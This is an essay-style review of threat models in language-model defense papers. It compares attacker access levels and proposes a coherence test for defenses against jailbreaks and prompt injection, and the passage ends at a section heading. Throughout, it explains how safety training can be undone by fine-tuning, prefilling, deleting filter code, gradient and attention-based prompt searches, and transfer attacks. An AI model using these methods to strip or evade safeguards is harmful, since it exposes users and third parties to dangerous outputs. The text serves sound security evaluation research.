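# Internally inconsistent threat models in published language model defenses

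## What is a threat model, and when does one contradict itself?

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, what budget the attacker has, and what the defender still controls. Papers that propose a defense for a language model usually include one, because no defense stops every attacker, and a claim of robustness means little unless the reader knows which attackers the defense is meant to stop. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) count the threat model as part of the defense and argue that without one, a defense is often either impossible or trivially easy to prove wrong.

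Some threat models contradict themselves. A paper may give the attacker a complete copy of the model, with everything needed to do calculations on it, but say that the attacker may not change the copy. This may be a real contradiction or only a limit on what the paper set out to test, depending on the wording and on where the model runs.

### Models and their attackers

A language model consists of a program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. The architecture specifies how many layers of calculation the program has, what each layer computes and in what order. The program cuts the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes these through the layers. The intermediate results are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token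 that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers find good weights with the help of gradients. Let w stand for the weights, x for a text, and L(w, x) for the loss, a number that is large when the model's output on x is far from the output the developer wants. The gradient of L with respect to w shows, for every single weight, which way to nudge it to shrink the loss and how much difference the nudge would make. One step of training is then

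w ← w − η · ∇_w L(w, x)

where η is a small step size. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a finished model, with a modest amount of new data. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone else who has the weights can use it to undo the lesson. The program can also compute a gradient with respect to the input. That one shows how to change the text so as to push the model towards a chosen answer while the weights stay as they are, which makes it useful for input-space attacks, the attacks that change only what the model reads.

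In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user through text that the model reads on the user's behalf. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vendor who hides instructions on a product page so that shopping agents buy a more expensive item. The vendor normally cannot modify the agent or the computer it runs on, whereas a jailbreaker who has downloaded the model controls both the model and the computer.

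### The parts of a threat model

Carlini and colleagues define a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For language models, it is useful to also specify the budget, the timing of the attack and the defender's position.

The goal determines what counts as a successful attack, and the distinction can be subtle. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defense for agents that use software tools, excludes some cases in which the user tells the agent to do whatever a file lists and the attacker can edit the file. It excludes those in which the user has left the harmful action entirely up to the file, because the agent is then only following the user's instructions.

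An attacker's knowledge is separate from its capability. *DefenseComposer* (2026), which stacks several defenses around a tool-using agent, lets the attacker control only the untrusted text that comes in from outside. In its adaptive tests, the attacker also knows which defenses are running and in what order, but still controls only that text. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an older study of defenses for image classifiers, lists what a defender might reveal or withhold: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness at test time, and query access. Its minimum for a compelling threat model is an attacker who knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. Carlini and colleagues go further and tell defenders to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, which security researchers call Kerckhoffs'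 principle.

An attacker's budget covers money, computing time and the number of queries. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give their attackers plenty of computing power because, they argue, a defense that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours does not rest on computational difficulty. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues more bluntly that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

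Timing is the order in which the attacker and the developer act. An attacker who plants poisoned documents on websites that developers scrape acts before training, while a jailbreaker acts after release. When a model's weights are published, the developer acts once, but attackers can keep acting for as long as copies exist, because nobody can take the release back. Zingg and colleagues conclude that the developer has to check the model before release on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it.

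The defender's position determines which of the attacker's moves the defense can block. In *AttriGuard* the defender is an administrator who manages the whole pipeline around the model. In *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a defense that rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the model, the defender works only on the prompt text, without access to weights, gradients or activations. An administrator's filter can stop an attacker who has to go through the administrator's server, but an attacker who runs their own copy of the model can bypass it.

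### From the chat page to the weights

Attackers differ most in how close they can get to the model. Roughly, the levels are these:

| Level of access | What the attacker can do | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chat page | Type messages and read answers | System prompt, filters, settings, weights |
| Plain API | Send requests from a program, often with a system prompt of the attacker's own | Filters, weights |
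| API with extras | Also see token probabilities, prefill answers or fine-tune, where the provider offers it | The weights file, the filters, the choice of extras |
| Full weights | Run, inspect and change every part of the model on the attacker's own machine | No technical control |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three similar levels of access: black-box, grey-box and white-box. They wrote about outside evaluators, but the terms also apply to attackers. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals, such as activations or token probabilities. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add a "no-box" level below these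 for an attacker who cannot query the system.

Token probabilities help an attacker because they show whether a small change to the prompt has made the forbidden answer more likely. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer so that the model continues from there. Anthropic's API documentation page *Create a Message* illustrates this with a harmless multiple-choice question whose answer already begins "The best answer is (", which leaves the model to supply a letter. An attacker can use the same feature to get a model past the point where it would have refused.

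The features that providers offer through their APIs keep changing. Providers typically return probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, according to *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025), and in a developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one participant quotes an OpenAI error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support them at all. Anthropic (2026) dropped prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, return an error if a request includes it. The documentation makes a small exception for customers who retry a refused request on another model, who may include the partial answer that the first model produced. In March 2026, *AttriGuard* described fine-tuning as a service that many commercial providers sell through their APIs. Two months later, OpenAI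 closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and after January 6, 2027, existing customers will not be able to start new jobs either. A threat model for a hosted model therefore needs a date and a list of features, because "API access" alone does not specify what the attacker can do.

None of these restrictions applies to someone who has the weights. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) points out that anyone who runs a model locally can prefill any answer and turn off any external filter.

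Papers also define the top level, white-box access, differently, so two papers can both write "white-box attacker" and mean attackers with quite different abilities. Charnock and colleagues include the ability to fine-tune. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines white-box access as downloading the weights and being able to "see or modify" the parameters and architecture. Carlini and colleagues define it only by what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues, whose three access settings range from full white-box to generated text only, list reading the parameters and computing gradients but not changing anything.

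### The coherence test

What follows is a working definition, not a result from the literature. Call everything that a threat model lets the attacker do its capability bundle. Let S be the set of granted capabilities, F the set that the threat model forbids, and B the attacker's budget. Write Cl_B(S), the closure of S within B, for everything the attacker could obtain by starting from S and taking steps whose total cost stays within B. The bundle is inconsistent if there is some capability f such that

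f ∈ F and f ∈ Cl_B(S), and the threat model names no barrier between the attacker and f.

A threat model contradicts itself if it rules out a capability that its other assumptions already give the attacker and doesn't specify what prevents the attacker from using it. Otherwise, the threat model is coherent.

A barrier is a fact about the deployment, such as a server that rejects the request or a chip that runs only code the defender has signed. Calling something "out of scope" is not a barrier, because it does not stop an attacker. A working barrier already removes f from the closure, but the last clause is still needed because readers cannot see the deployment. If an exclusion depends on a locked server, the paper has to mention the server.

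Suppose a threat model says that an attacker has the weights file and can compute gradients, but cannot delete one line of the code that runs the model. That line passes each finished answer to a filter and replaces harmful answers with a refusal. Here S contains reading the weights, running the model and computing gradients, and F contains deleting the line. To compute a gradient, the attacker has to load the weights into a program and run it forwards to get the output, then backwards to get the gradient. That program is a text file on the attacker's own disk. Deleting a line from it takes a few seconds, and B already covers the computing time for the gradients. The deletion is therefore in Cl_B(S), nothing prevents it, and the bundle is inconsistent.

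The same attacker could also fine-tune the model with little extra work. The training step above requires only the gradient with respect to the weights, which the attacker can compute, and one subtraction to update the weights.

The defender can make the bundle coherent by running the model on a server and giving the attacker only API access. The attacker then can't reach the line of code or the weights, and gets gradients only if the server returns them. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements called structured access, in which evaluators use some grey-box and white-box tools through an API without direct access to the parameters. An attacker behind an interface like that might have gradients but no power to edit anything. The contradiction in the example comes from the attacker having the weights file, so if a paper grants "gradients" without stating where the model runs, the reader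 has to guess which case applies.

The test also applies to attackers who never touch the weights. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, examined a defense by Kumar and colleagues that uses a second model to check whether any substring of the user's text is a harmful instruction. Its certified guarantee assumes that the attacker adds a string of characters to a fixed harmful instruction. When Schwinn and colleagues reworded the instruction to look innocent and searched for a new string to go with it, the second model did not flag the text and the attacked model began a harmful answer. The guarantee still held for the inputs it covered, but the defense had no reason to assume a fixed instruction, since the attacker types both the instruction and the string.

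Carlini and colleagues come near the idea of a named barrier in their discussion of secrets. They accept that a defender may keep something small from the attacker, as cryptographers do with keys, but they want the defender to justify this by showing that the secret is easy to replace if it leaks and that the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to a classifier's output. An attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract it from the returned output to recover the vector, so in the notation above, the secret was already in Cl_B(S).

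The main weakness of the test is that nobody can list every capability in Cl_B(S), and some of them are surprising. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers used the token probabilities from an API to infer details of a model's size and architecture. Schwinn and colleagues showed in 2023 that a person with the weights can adjust the embeddings directly instead of writing text. On Llama2-7b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, this made the model begin its answer as the attacker wanted for every prompt in a standard set, after about nine passes through the model on average. Someone writing a threat model before such a result could exclude the capability in good faith. The closure also depends on B. Cl_B(S) can only grow as the budget grows, so a paper's exclusions are harder to defend if it assumes an attacker with enormous resources. A threat model clearly contradicts itself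 when the step it forbids takes few resources and everybody in the field knows how to do it, such as deleting a line of code or fine-tuning a downloaded model. It is debatable whether forbidding the theft of weights from a company's servers is also a contradiction.

### Inconsistent, narrow and unrealistic

Defenders have to restrict the attacker somehow, so a restriction is not in itself a contradiction. Carlini and colleagues mention that an unconstrained attacker could flip bits in the weights or put a backdoor into the model, and no defense against misleading inputs can protect against that. A threat model passes the test if it restricts the attacker by granting the attacker less, or by identifying something that enforces the restriction.

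*AlcaTRAz* has a narrow threat model and says so openly. Its attacker can submit prompts to a model behind the defense. Fine-tuning and tampering with the model's internals are out of scope, which is coherent because submitting prompts allows neither. The paper also makes no claim about an attacker who knows the rule that rewrites the prompts, names this as a central limitation, and acknowledges that its experiments measure only an attacker who is unaware of any defense. By the rules of Carlini and colleagues, an attack from outside the stated threat model would be useful research but not a "break" of the defense. They also see no justification for studying attackers who do not know that a defense exists, and regard stopping them as the bare minimum. Stating these limits therefore keeps the paper from contradicting itself, but does not make its result more significant.

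Another way to handle a narrow threat model is to test outside it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats prefilling as a different threat model from the prompt-only jailbreaks in its main study, but tests it too. Across five models, the defense cut the average attack success rate under prefilling (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden output) from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate for Llama3-8B stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%. Anyone considering releasing that model's weights needs to know this, and tests of prompts alone would not have shown it.

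It is not always clear whether a threat model is narrow or inconsistent. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark of jailbreaks, gives its white-box attacker full access to parameters, gradients and architecture, but does not assume that the attacker can fine-tune the model or prefill its answers. Both abilities lie in the closure of that access. The paper omits them for reasons of scope, to concentrate the evaluation on jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behavior. The list of abilities is inconsistent if it describes a person, but merely narrow if it states which attacks the benchmark covers. The second reading is probably fairer, since the paper says that it studies prompt-based attacks. It would still be a mistake to cite the benchmark as evidence that a defense holds against people who have the weights.

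A bundle can also pass the test and still describe an attacker few defenders will face. The gradients-only attacker behind a structured-access API is coherent, but Charnock and colleagues class white-box access as beyond the current state of the art even for outside evaluators, so a defense that is safe only against this attacker has few deployments to protect. Similarly, a provider can coherently assume that customers will never learn how its filter works because it keeps the details secret. But such secrets tend not to last, which is why Kerckhoffs' principle exists.

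A well-known threat model in image research is unrealistic but consistent. It lets the attacker change each pixel of a picture by at most a small amount ε. A person who can change a pixel a little can also change it a lot, but the limit is part of the attacker's goal. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a small change, so a classifier that now answers "dog" has made a mistake. If the attacker swaps in a photograph of a dog instead, "dog" is the correct answer. Carlini and colleagues admit that this threat model is "highly limited" and matches real threats poorly. They keep it because it is exact, and because a defense that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones.

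The same justification for limiting the attacker's method does not apply to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that a harmful answer is a failure whatever the input was, so the attacker's goal sets no natural limit on the method. An attacker who wants the answer and holds the weights has no reason not to modify them.

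## Why do papers give the attacker gradients but not the power to change the model?

The practice of giving the attacker gradients but not the power to change the model comes from research on image classifiers. Someone attacking an image classifier has no use for a changed copy of it, so the researchers lost nothing by forbidding changes. But many people who attack language models would benefit from changing the model. Some papers can still justify the restriction on other grounds, which determine what they can claim about their defenses.

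### A fixed model and a changed picture

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes research on misleading inputs as a game. The defender trains a model to label inputs, and the attacker wins by producing an input that the model mislabels. In one example, a pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated system that recognizes copyrighted broadcasts. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, since viewers will tolerate this as long as they can enjoy the fight.

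If the pirate gets a copy of the recognition model, they can use its gradient with respect to the input to find changes to the picture that would mislead the model. Editing the copy wouldn't help, because even if the pirate fine-tuned it to let every stream through, the original would still block this one.

The usual measure of robustness also assumes a fixed model. Carlini and colleagues give it, for a classifier f, as

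E_(x,y) [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ such that D(x, x′) < ε

x is a natural picture, y is its correct label, D measures how much two pictures differ, and L is the loss. The attacker chooses x′, but the classifier f stays fixed because it is what the researcher wants to measure. If the attacker could also choose f, they could get a very high loss by picking any function that mislabels everything, and the result would contain no information about the defender's classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this point in a footnote to *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, the workshop version of their position paper. They write that an attacker who could fine-tune an image classifier could simply train it to have low accuracy, which would be a trivial attack.

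For image classifiers, assuming that the attacker couldn't change the model was realistic and kept the measurement meaningful. "White-box" came to mean an attacker who can inspect the whole model but not change it. The definition that Nasr and colleagues use for language models still follows this pattern, although it gives the attacker parameter gradients, which are mainly used for training.

### When the attacker wants the answer itself

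A wrong label helps the pirate only if the real recognition system produces it, but instructions for building a weapon are equally useful to a criminal whichever program wrote them. A criminal who fine-tunes a downloaded model until it gives those instructions has therefore succeeded, even though the model is no longer the one the developer released.

Rando and colleagues observe that threat models have become more permissive because attackers can let a language model's general abilities decay as long as it still gives them the harmful information. In older work, the strongest attackers could see the weights but could not alter what the model did. Attackers on language models can also fine-tune the model or prune it (delete some of its weights). Schwinn and colleagues list harms that require no access to a commercial model and no contact with its users, such as spreading hazardous knowledge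 or misinformation, or running bots that pose as people on social media. An attacker can cause all of these harms with a model on their own computer.

Gilmer and colleagues write that a game may be missing something important about the system it models if the attacker has an easier route to the goal that does not involve a labeling error. The same test works for jailbreaks if "labeling error" is replaced with "cleverly optimized prompt". An attacker who has the weights usually does have an easier route. Nasr and colleagues note that greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard gradient-based search for a jailbreaking suffix, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimize 20 tokens. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, needed at most 16 training steps on at most 128 examples for their fine-tuning attacks.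 An attacker with enough compute for the search will normally have enough for the fine-tuning too. Some kinds of tampering require no training, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who host a model themselves can manipulate its internal representations with far fewer resources.

This problem was described in print within months of the first GCG attacks. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) reconsidered the threat model they had inherited from computer vision. They dropped the limit on the size of the change, since nobody inspects a chatbot's input to see whether it looks natural. They limited the attacker's computation instead, to 513,000 model evaluations in their experiments, arguing that attacks on text take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. An attacker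 with the weights of an open or leaked model, they wrote, could remove its alignment by fine-tuning, "making adversarial attacks unnecessary".

They concluded that robustness to white-box attackers should be "only an aspirational goal" and aimed instead for grey-box robustness, where the attacker cannot access the language model's parameters or key parts of the defense, such as the moderation models. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" in nearly the opposite sense. Their main example was ChatGPT, whose parameters are secret. They also tested white-box variants of their defenses, including a filter for unnatural text, but did so to measure the defenses' strength, not to represent an attacker who has downloaded the model.

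They called the white-box setting uninteresting for open models partly because many open models at the time had no safety training to defend. That reason is weaker now because developers publish open-weight models with safety training and researchers publish defenses for them, so the setting matters. The argument about fine-tuning applies fully to these models.

There is still a legitimate scientific reason to forbid editing the model. Rando and colleagues think the field's permissive threat models make progress hard to measure, and they recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems when the aim is to understand something rather than to secure a product. One such sub-problem is measuring how well a model's fixed weights resist optimized text, and the jailbreak benchmark of Xu and colleagues comes close to it. Such a study can support a claim about the model's trained refusals. Rando and colleagues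 also want papers to state whether they are doing science or security, and the restriction causes trouble when a paper does science but claims to do security.

### When somebody else runs the model

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker can have gradients without being able to change the model under attack. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model and builds an agent that reads customers' email. An attacker can download the same model, compute gradients on it and use them to optimize a malicious message. The attacker wants the company's agent to send money using the company's passwords, and editing the attacker's own copy of the model would not change that agent.

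*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) states such a threat model in unusual detail. While the model reads the result of a tool call, such as a web page or an email, the defense subtracts from its activations a fixed direction associated with treating text as an instruction. The attacker knows the weights, the algorithm, the layers where the subtraction happens and, in the hardest test, the exact direction and its strength. But the attacker controls only the content of tool results, and cannot change the system prompt, the user's message, the tool descriptions or the generation settings, or run code on the serving machines. These assumptions are consistent because, as Russinovich notes, open weights alone "give no access to the agent's tools, credentials or infrastructure".

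The same reasoning holds when the defender publishes the weights. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to ignore instructions in untrusted data and released two of them, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, for others to deploy. They assume that the user, the agent and the model provider are trustworthy. The attacker knows the user's prompt and the chat template and can insert text into the untrusted data, but cannot change the trusted messages or the software that assembles the input. Anyone can undo this defense on their own machine in an afternoon, but it protects the people who run the model, so they have no reason to.

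Several other defenses against prompt injection have the same structure. *LocalAlign* (2026) gives the attacker white-box access but control over only the untrusted part of the input. *RedVisor* (2026) gives the attacker all the parameters, including those of the small add-on module that performs the defense. It also specifies that the defender controls the inference pipeline, which is the barrier the coherence test requires.

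These threat models support claims that an operator who runs the defended model unchanged is protected, to the measured degree, against third parties who have studied the weights and can plant text. They do not cover a user who wants harmful information from the model. Chen and colleagues explicitly rule out jailbreaks because they assume the user is benign.

A threat model can coherently grant the attacker gradients and forbid editing the model when the attacker's goal requires the victim's copy. Prompt injection usually requires that copy and jailbreaking usually doesn't, but there are exceptions. Jain and colleagues mention a customer service chatbot that an attacker manipulates into granting a refund or revealing protected information. This attacker is an ordinary user typing into the chat, as in a jailbreak, but a private copy of the model cannot pay out a refund.

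It is therefore not enough to call a defense "deployed" without specifying who runs the model. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) breaks and then rebuilds a jailbreak detector that works on a model's hidden states. Its attacker has the weights, activations and gradients but cannot modify the weights, and the paper presents this as the worst case for a deployed defense. An attack succeeds if the output is unsafe and the detector does not flag it. The restriction is reasonable when the model runs on a server that the defender controls, and the experiment measures what gets past the detector in that setting. But someone who has the weights and only wants unsafe text can run the model on their own machine without the detector, and the experiment cannot show whether that person would succeed.

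### Gradients from a substitute model

A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's server, so attackers don't have its gradients. They can compute gradients on a different model and hope that inputs that mislead it will also mislead the hosted one. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes this method for classifiers. The attacker sends inputs to the victim's model, records the labels, trains a substitute on them, crafts misleading inputs on the substitute and sends those to the victim. With 800 queries, the attack misled a classifier hosted by Amazon on 96.19% of inputs and one hosted by Google on 88.94%. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports a rate of 84.24% for a neural network hosted by MetaMind.

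In a threat model of this kind, the attacker has gradients on a substitute model but cannot edit the target, because it sits on the provider's server. The attacker can edit the substitute freely, and must do so in the 2016 attacks, which involve training it. *AISA* (2026), a jailbreak defense, has a similar main threat model, in which the attacker can run white-box attacks on local models but has only black-box access to the target, and success is judged by the final text. *AISA* also tests versions of the model that have undergone hostile fine-tuning, but treats them as extreme cases outside its core assumptions.

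How much such a test reveals depends on how well attacks transfer, and the evidence for language models is mixed. Schwinn and colleagues cite work by Zou and colleagues in which models with 7 billion parameters were good enough substitutes for attacking even the largest commercial models of 2023, including GPT-4. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) found that such optimized strings failed to jailbreak many of the models tested, and that open models trained on preferences between answers were extremely robust to them. If few transferred attacks succeed, the defense may be strong, or the substitute may resemble the target too little.

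A transfer test supports only the claim that the hosted model resists text that attackers optimized on the particular substitutes used in the test. That claim no longer holds if the provider releases the weights or somebody steals them, because the attacker can then compute gradients on the target itself or edit it. The claim also matters only when the hosted model can do something that the substitute can't. If the substitute already contains the dangerous knowledge, the attacker can fine-tune the substitute instead of attacking the hosted model.

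### Testing with a stronger attacker than the real one

Some papers give the attacker gradients without assuming that any real attacker has them. *SecPO* (2026), a defense in the spirit of *Meta-SecAlign*, trains models to resist prompt injection and is also tested against white-box attacks. It states plainly that these attacks need access beyond its threat model. They are meant to be stronger than the attacks the defense should face in use. Carlini and colleagues justify such tests on the grounds that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

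The logic is easier to check in symbols. For a set of attacks A, let R(A) be the success rate of the best attack in the set, and let r(A) be the success rate of the best one that testers have found. Two facts follow directly:

r(A) ≤ R(A), because testers can only miss attacks

R(A) ≤ R(B) whenever B contains everything in A

The stress-test argument is valid. If a defender could show that R(B) is small for a powerful attacker B, R(A) would have to be small for every weaker attacker A.

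A stress test for a hosted model might sensibly give the attacker gradients but forbid editing the model. Gradients help an attacker find a prompt, but the prompt itself is ordinary text that a user with no access to the weights could type, so a successful white-box search over prompts proves that a working prompt exists. Success by fine-tuning or by attacking embeddings doesn't prove this. Fine-tuning changes the model, and embedding attacks produce vectors that, as Schwinn and colleagues point out, do not correspond to words.

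Che and colleagues argue that evaluators should allow tampering anyway, even for models that users can reach only through an API, much as engineers design buildings to carry several times the load they expect. There are too many possible inputs to test them all (there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the universe), so evaluators need an indirect way to estimate what they have missed. Successful tampering does not produce a usable prompt, so the argument depends on whether it predicts the success of prompts in practice.

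To find out, they applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose some of its knowledge, in this case biology that could help in making weapons. Including checkpoints from different stages of training and one model published by other researchers, they had 65 models. They attacked each model with five input-space attacks and six kinds of tampering, and measured how many multiple-choice questions about the removed knowledge it answered correctly after each attack. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input-space attacks.

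A harder test used an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the part of the team building the defenses. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. So if fine-tuning recovers little from a model, a developer has some reason to expect that new prompts will recover little too. The five exceptions rule out a stronger conclusion, and the evidence is also limited because all the models descend from the same original. In a parallel experiment on jailbreaks, fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but the researchers tested only nine models and found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between the results of the two methods.

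The opposite result, in which tampering succeeds, is much harder to interpret for a hosted model. Representation rerouting, the unlearning method that scored best in the study, lowered accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, roughly chance. The best input attack raised it to 0.28 and the best tampering attack to 0.66. A provider who serves this model through an API without offering fine-tuning may be quite safe from the prompt attacks known today. A test that nearly every defense fails is conservative, but it does little to help the provider choose between them. The only method in the study that held up fairly well against tampering, at 0.36, left a model whose text was often not fluent.

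Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, also looked for tests that predict the results of others requiring far more compute. Embedding attacks and direct prompting, in which the tester simply asks for the harmful content, predicted the success of a whole ensemble of attacks with a rank correlation of up to 0.94, using about a thousandth of the compute. Direct prompting was predictive even though it rarely succeeds by itself. Such a correlation is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't limit how often stronger attacks succeed, because the model that ranks as most robust on the proxy can still fall to most of the ensemble.

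### Why low attack success on inputs bounds nothing for a tamperer

For an open-weight model, a white-box attacker who can't edit the model is weaker than the real attacker, who can combine input attacks with tampering. The real attacker can still use every input attack, so their best attack succeeds at least as often. Even if the defender knows the highest success rate of input attacks exactly, and that rate is low, it doesn't limit how high the real attacker's success rate could be.

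The deletable line of code from the coherence test is an extreme case. If it replaced every answer with a refusal, R(I) would be exactly zero, but R(T) would be as high as without the line. The rerouted model in the study by Che and colleagues is a realistic case. An evaluator who tested the model only through its inputs would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but anyone who could tamper with the model could still recover most of it.

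Testing an open-weight model with adversarial inputs is informative when the defense fails. An attacker who can edit the weights can also type prompts, so if a prompt gets through, the model is certainly unsafe against that attacker. Like resistance to small changes in an image, resistance to optimized prompts is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

Even when the attacker can change only the input, defenders do not know R(I), the best result any attack could achieve. They know r(I), the best result of the searches they ran. Since r(I) ≤ R(I), this is only a lower bound, and a safety claim needs an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and they note that the exact worst case is usually too hard to compute. A proof would give an upper bound, but Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled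 defenses for language models while harm has no formal definition and the space of attacks has no clear limits.

Image researchers learned that a failed search for adversarial images can make a defense look secure when it isn't. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference that claimed, without proof, to be secure against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which made the gradients useless for guiding a search. Standard attacks failed, but images that fooled the models still existed, and attackers could find them by working around the bad gradients.

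A similar case involves SecAlign, a language model defense and the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign. The GCG attack had a success rate near 0% against it. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist tokens to swap in, then tries them and keeps the best. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) investigated the low success rate by comparing GCG with a search that made its shortlist without the gradient. The two made almost the same progress, so GCG was gaining almost nothing from its full access to the weights.

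They then kept the same kind of attacker but changed its objective. GCG is optimized to make a chosen output more probable. Their attack is optimized to shift the model's attention, the internal quantities that govern how much each token draws on the others, towards the injected instruction. It succeeded in 75% of cases against a SecAlign-defended version of Mistral and 57% against one of Llama-3. The comparison with GCG is imperfect because they also raised the number of tokens the attacker could add from 20 to 25 and let some of them come before the instruction. GCG also began to succeed when allowed more tokens, although it remained the weaker attack. They see no natural reason for a 20-token limit, since an agent may read emails and web pages of almost any length.

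The assumption that gradients give the attacker the most dangerous inputs comes from image research, where automated searches on classifiers beat humans and reliably found the worst cases. On language models, Rando and colleagues write, the best attacks often come from human experts, who use persuasion, role-play and long conversations that no optimizer would find. A white-box test that uses only an optimizer can therefore be weaker than a black-box test by a skilled person. Russinovich's results offer some support for this, although the samples differ and are small. Gradient attacks that used the exact deployed direction succeeded in at most 2 of 52 episodes, while an automated search that saw only the model's outputs and varied the wording of the injected instruction succeeded in 3 of 18.

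## Which published defenses assume capabilities that conflict?

Conflicts in published threat models take four main forms. Some papers let the attacker read the model's internals but not change them. Others allow one kind of tampering (changing a model's weights, activations or architecture to remove a safeguard) but exclude another that needs the same access. Some defenses assume that the weights are public but that the defender still controls how people fine-tune or run the model. Finally, a paper may test a coherent attacker but claim protection against attackers it never tested. Several of these conflicts disappear if the model runs on the defender's server, so a paper that fails the coherence test for an open-weight model can pass it for a hosted one.

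### Reading the model but not changing it

Unlike Nasr and colleagues, some researchers count editing the model as part of white-box access. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a paper on fragile safety training, includes direct changes to parameters and activations in its definition, and *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025), a survey, lists model modification as a family of white-box attacks. A paper that grants "full white-box access" therefore needs to state whether this includes editing and, if not, what prevents the attacker from editing the model.

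*Revisiting JBShield* forbids the attacker from changing the weights or the calibration set, which is the data the defender uses to adjust the detector. It does not specify a server that would enforce either restriction, so the reader has to assume one.

The benchmark by Xu and colleagues is harder to judge. It excludes fine-tuning and prefilling attacks to study jailbreaks that "arise from the model's own behavior, rather than from external manipulations". White-box defenders get more than white-box attackers, because they can fine-tune the model and monitor its internal representations while it runs. Xu and colleagues describe nothing that would stop attackers with the same level of access from fine-tuning the model too.

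The stated reason works fairly well for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model has different weights, so its harmful answers are weak evidence about how the original would have behaved. But prefilling changes no weights. It exploits the model's tendency to continue an answer that has started out compliant. LLM-Adaptive, one of the attacks in the benchmark, exploits the same tendency by searching for prompts that make the model open its answer with a word such as "Sure". Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct it succeeded in 97% of cases, using an average of about 444,000 tokens and 11 minutes. Someone who runs the model can write that opening word without any search. If getting the model to say "Sure" through a prompt search reveals its own behavior, it is hard to see why writing the word directly is an external manipulation.

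The exclusions affect the attack results less than one might expect, because the benchmark hardly uses its white-box attacker. It tests 13 attacks, and the paper's taxonomy marks all of them as needing only queries to the target, although one, LLM-Adaptive, also uses a surrogate model, and the paper elsewhere describes it as white-box. The taxonomy also lists six attacks that need full white-box access, including GCG, but the benchmark tests none of them. The results therefore mostly describe attackers who send prompts to a model and cannot fine-tune it unless the provider lets them.

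Readers could misinterpret the comparison of defenses. Xu and colleagues tested five of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two models that anyone can download. Hidden State Guard, which inspects the model's internal representations and blocks suspicious prompts before the model answers, did best. It cut the success rate of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96% on both models. Circuit breakers, a defense that retrains the model, cut success rates on Llama by 24% to 100%, depending on the attack.

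A provider can use this ranking as it stands, but it is nearly useless to a developer who is about to publish a model's weights. Only one of the five defenses, circuit breakers, is part of the weights. The other four are wrapper defenses, which are safeguards outside the weights such as a filter, a system prompt or an output check, and people who download the model don't have to run them.

On balance, the threat model is narrow but stated, although the stated reason holds for only one of the two exclusions.

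### Abliteration without fine-tuning, and the reverse

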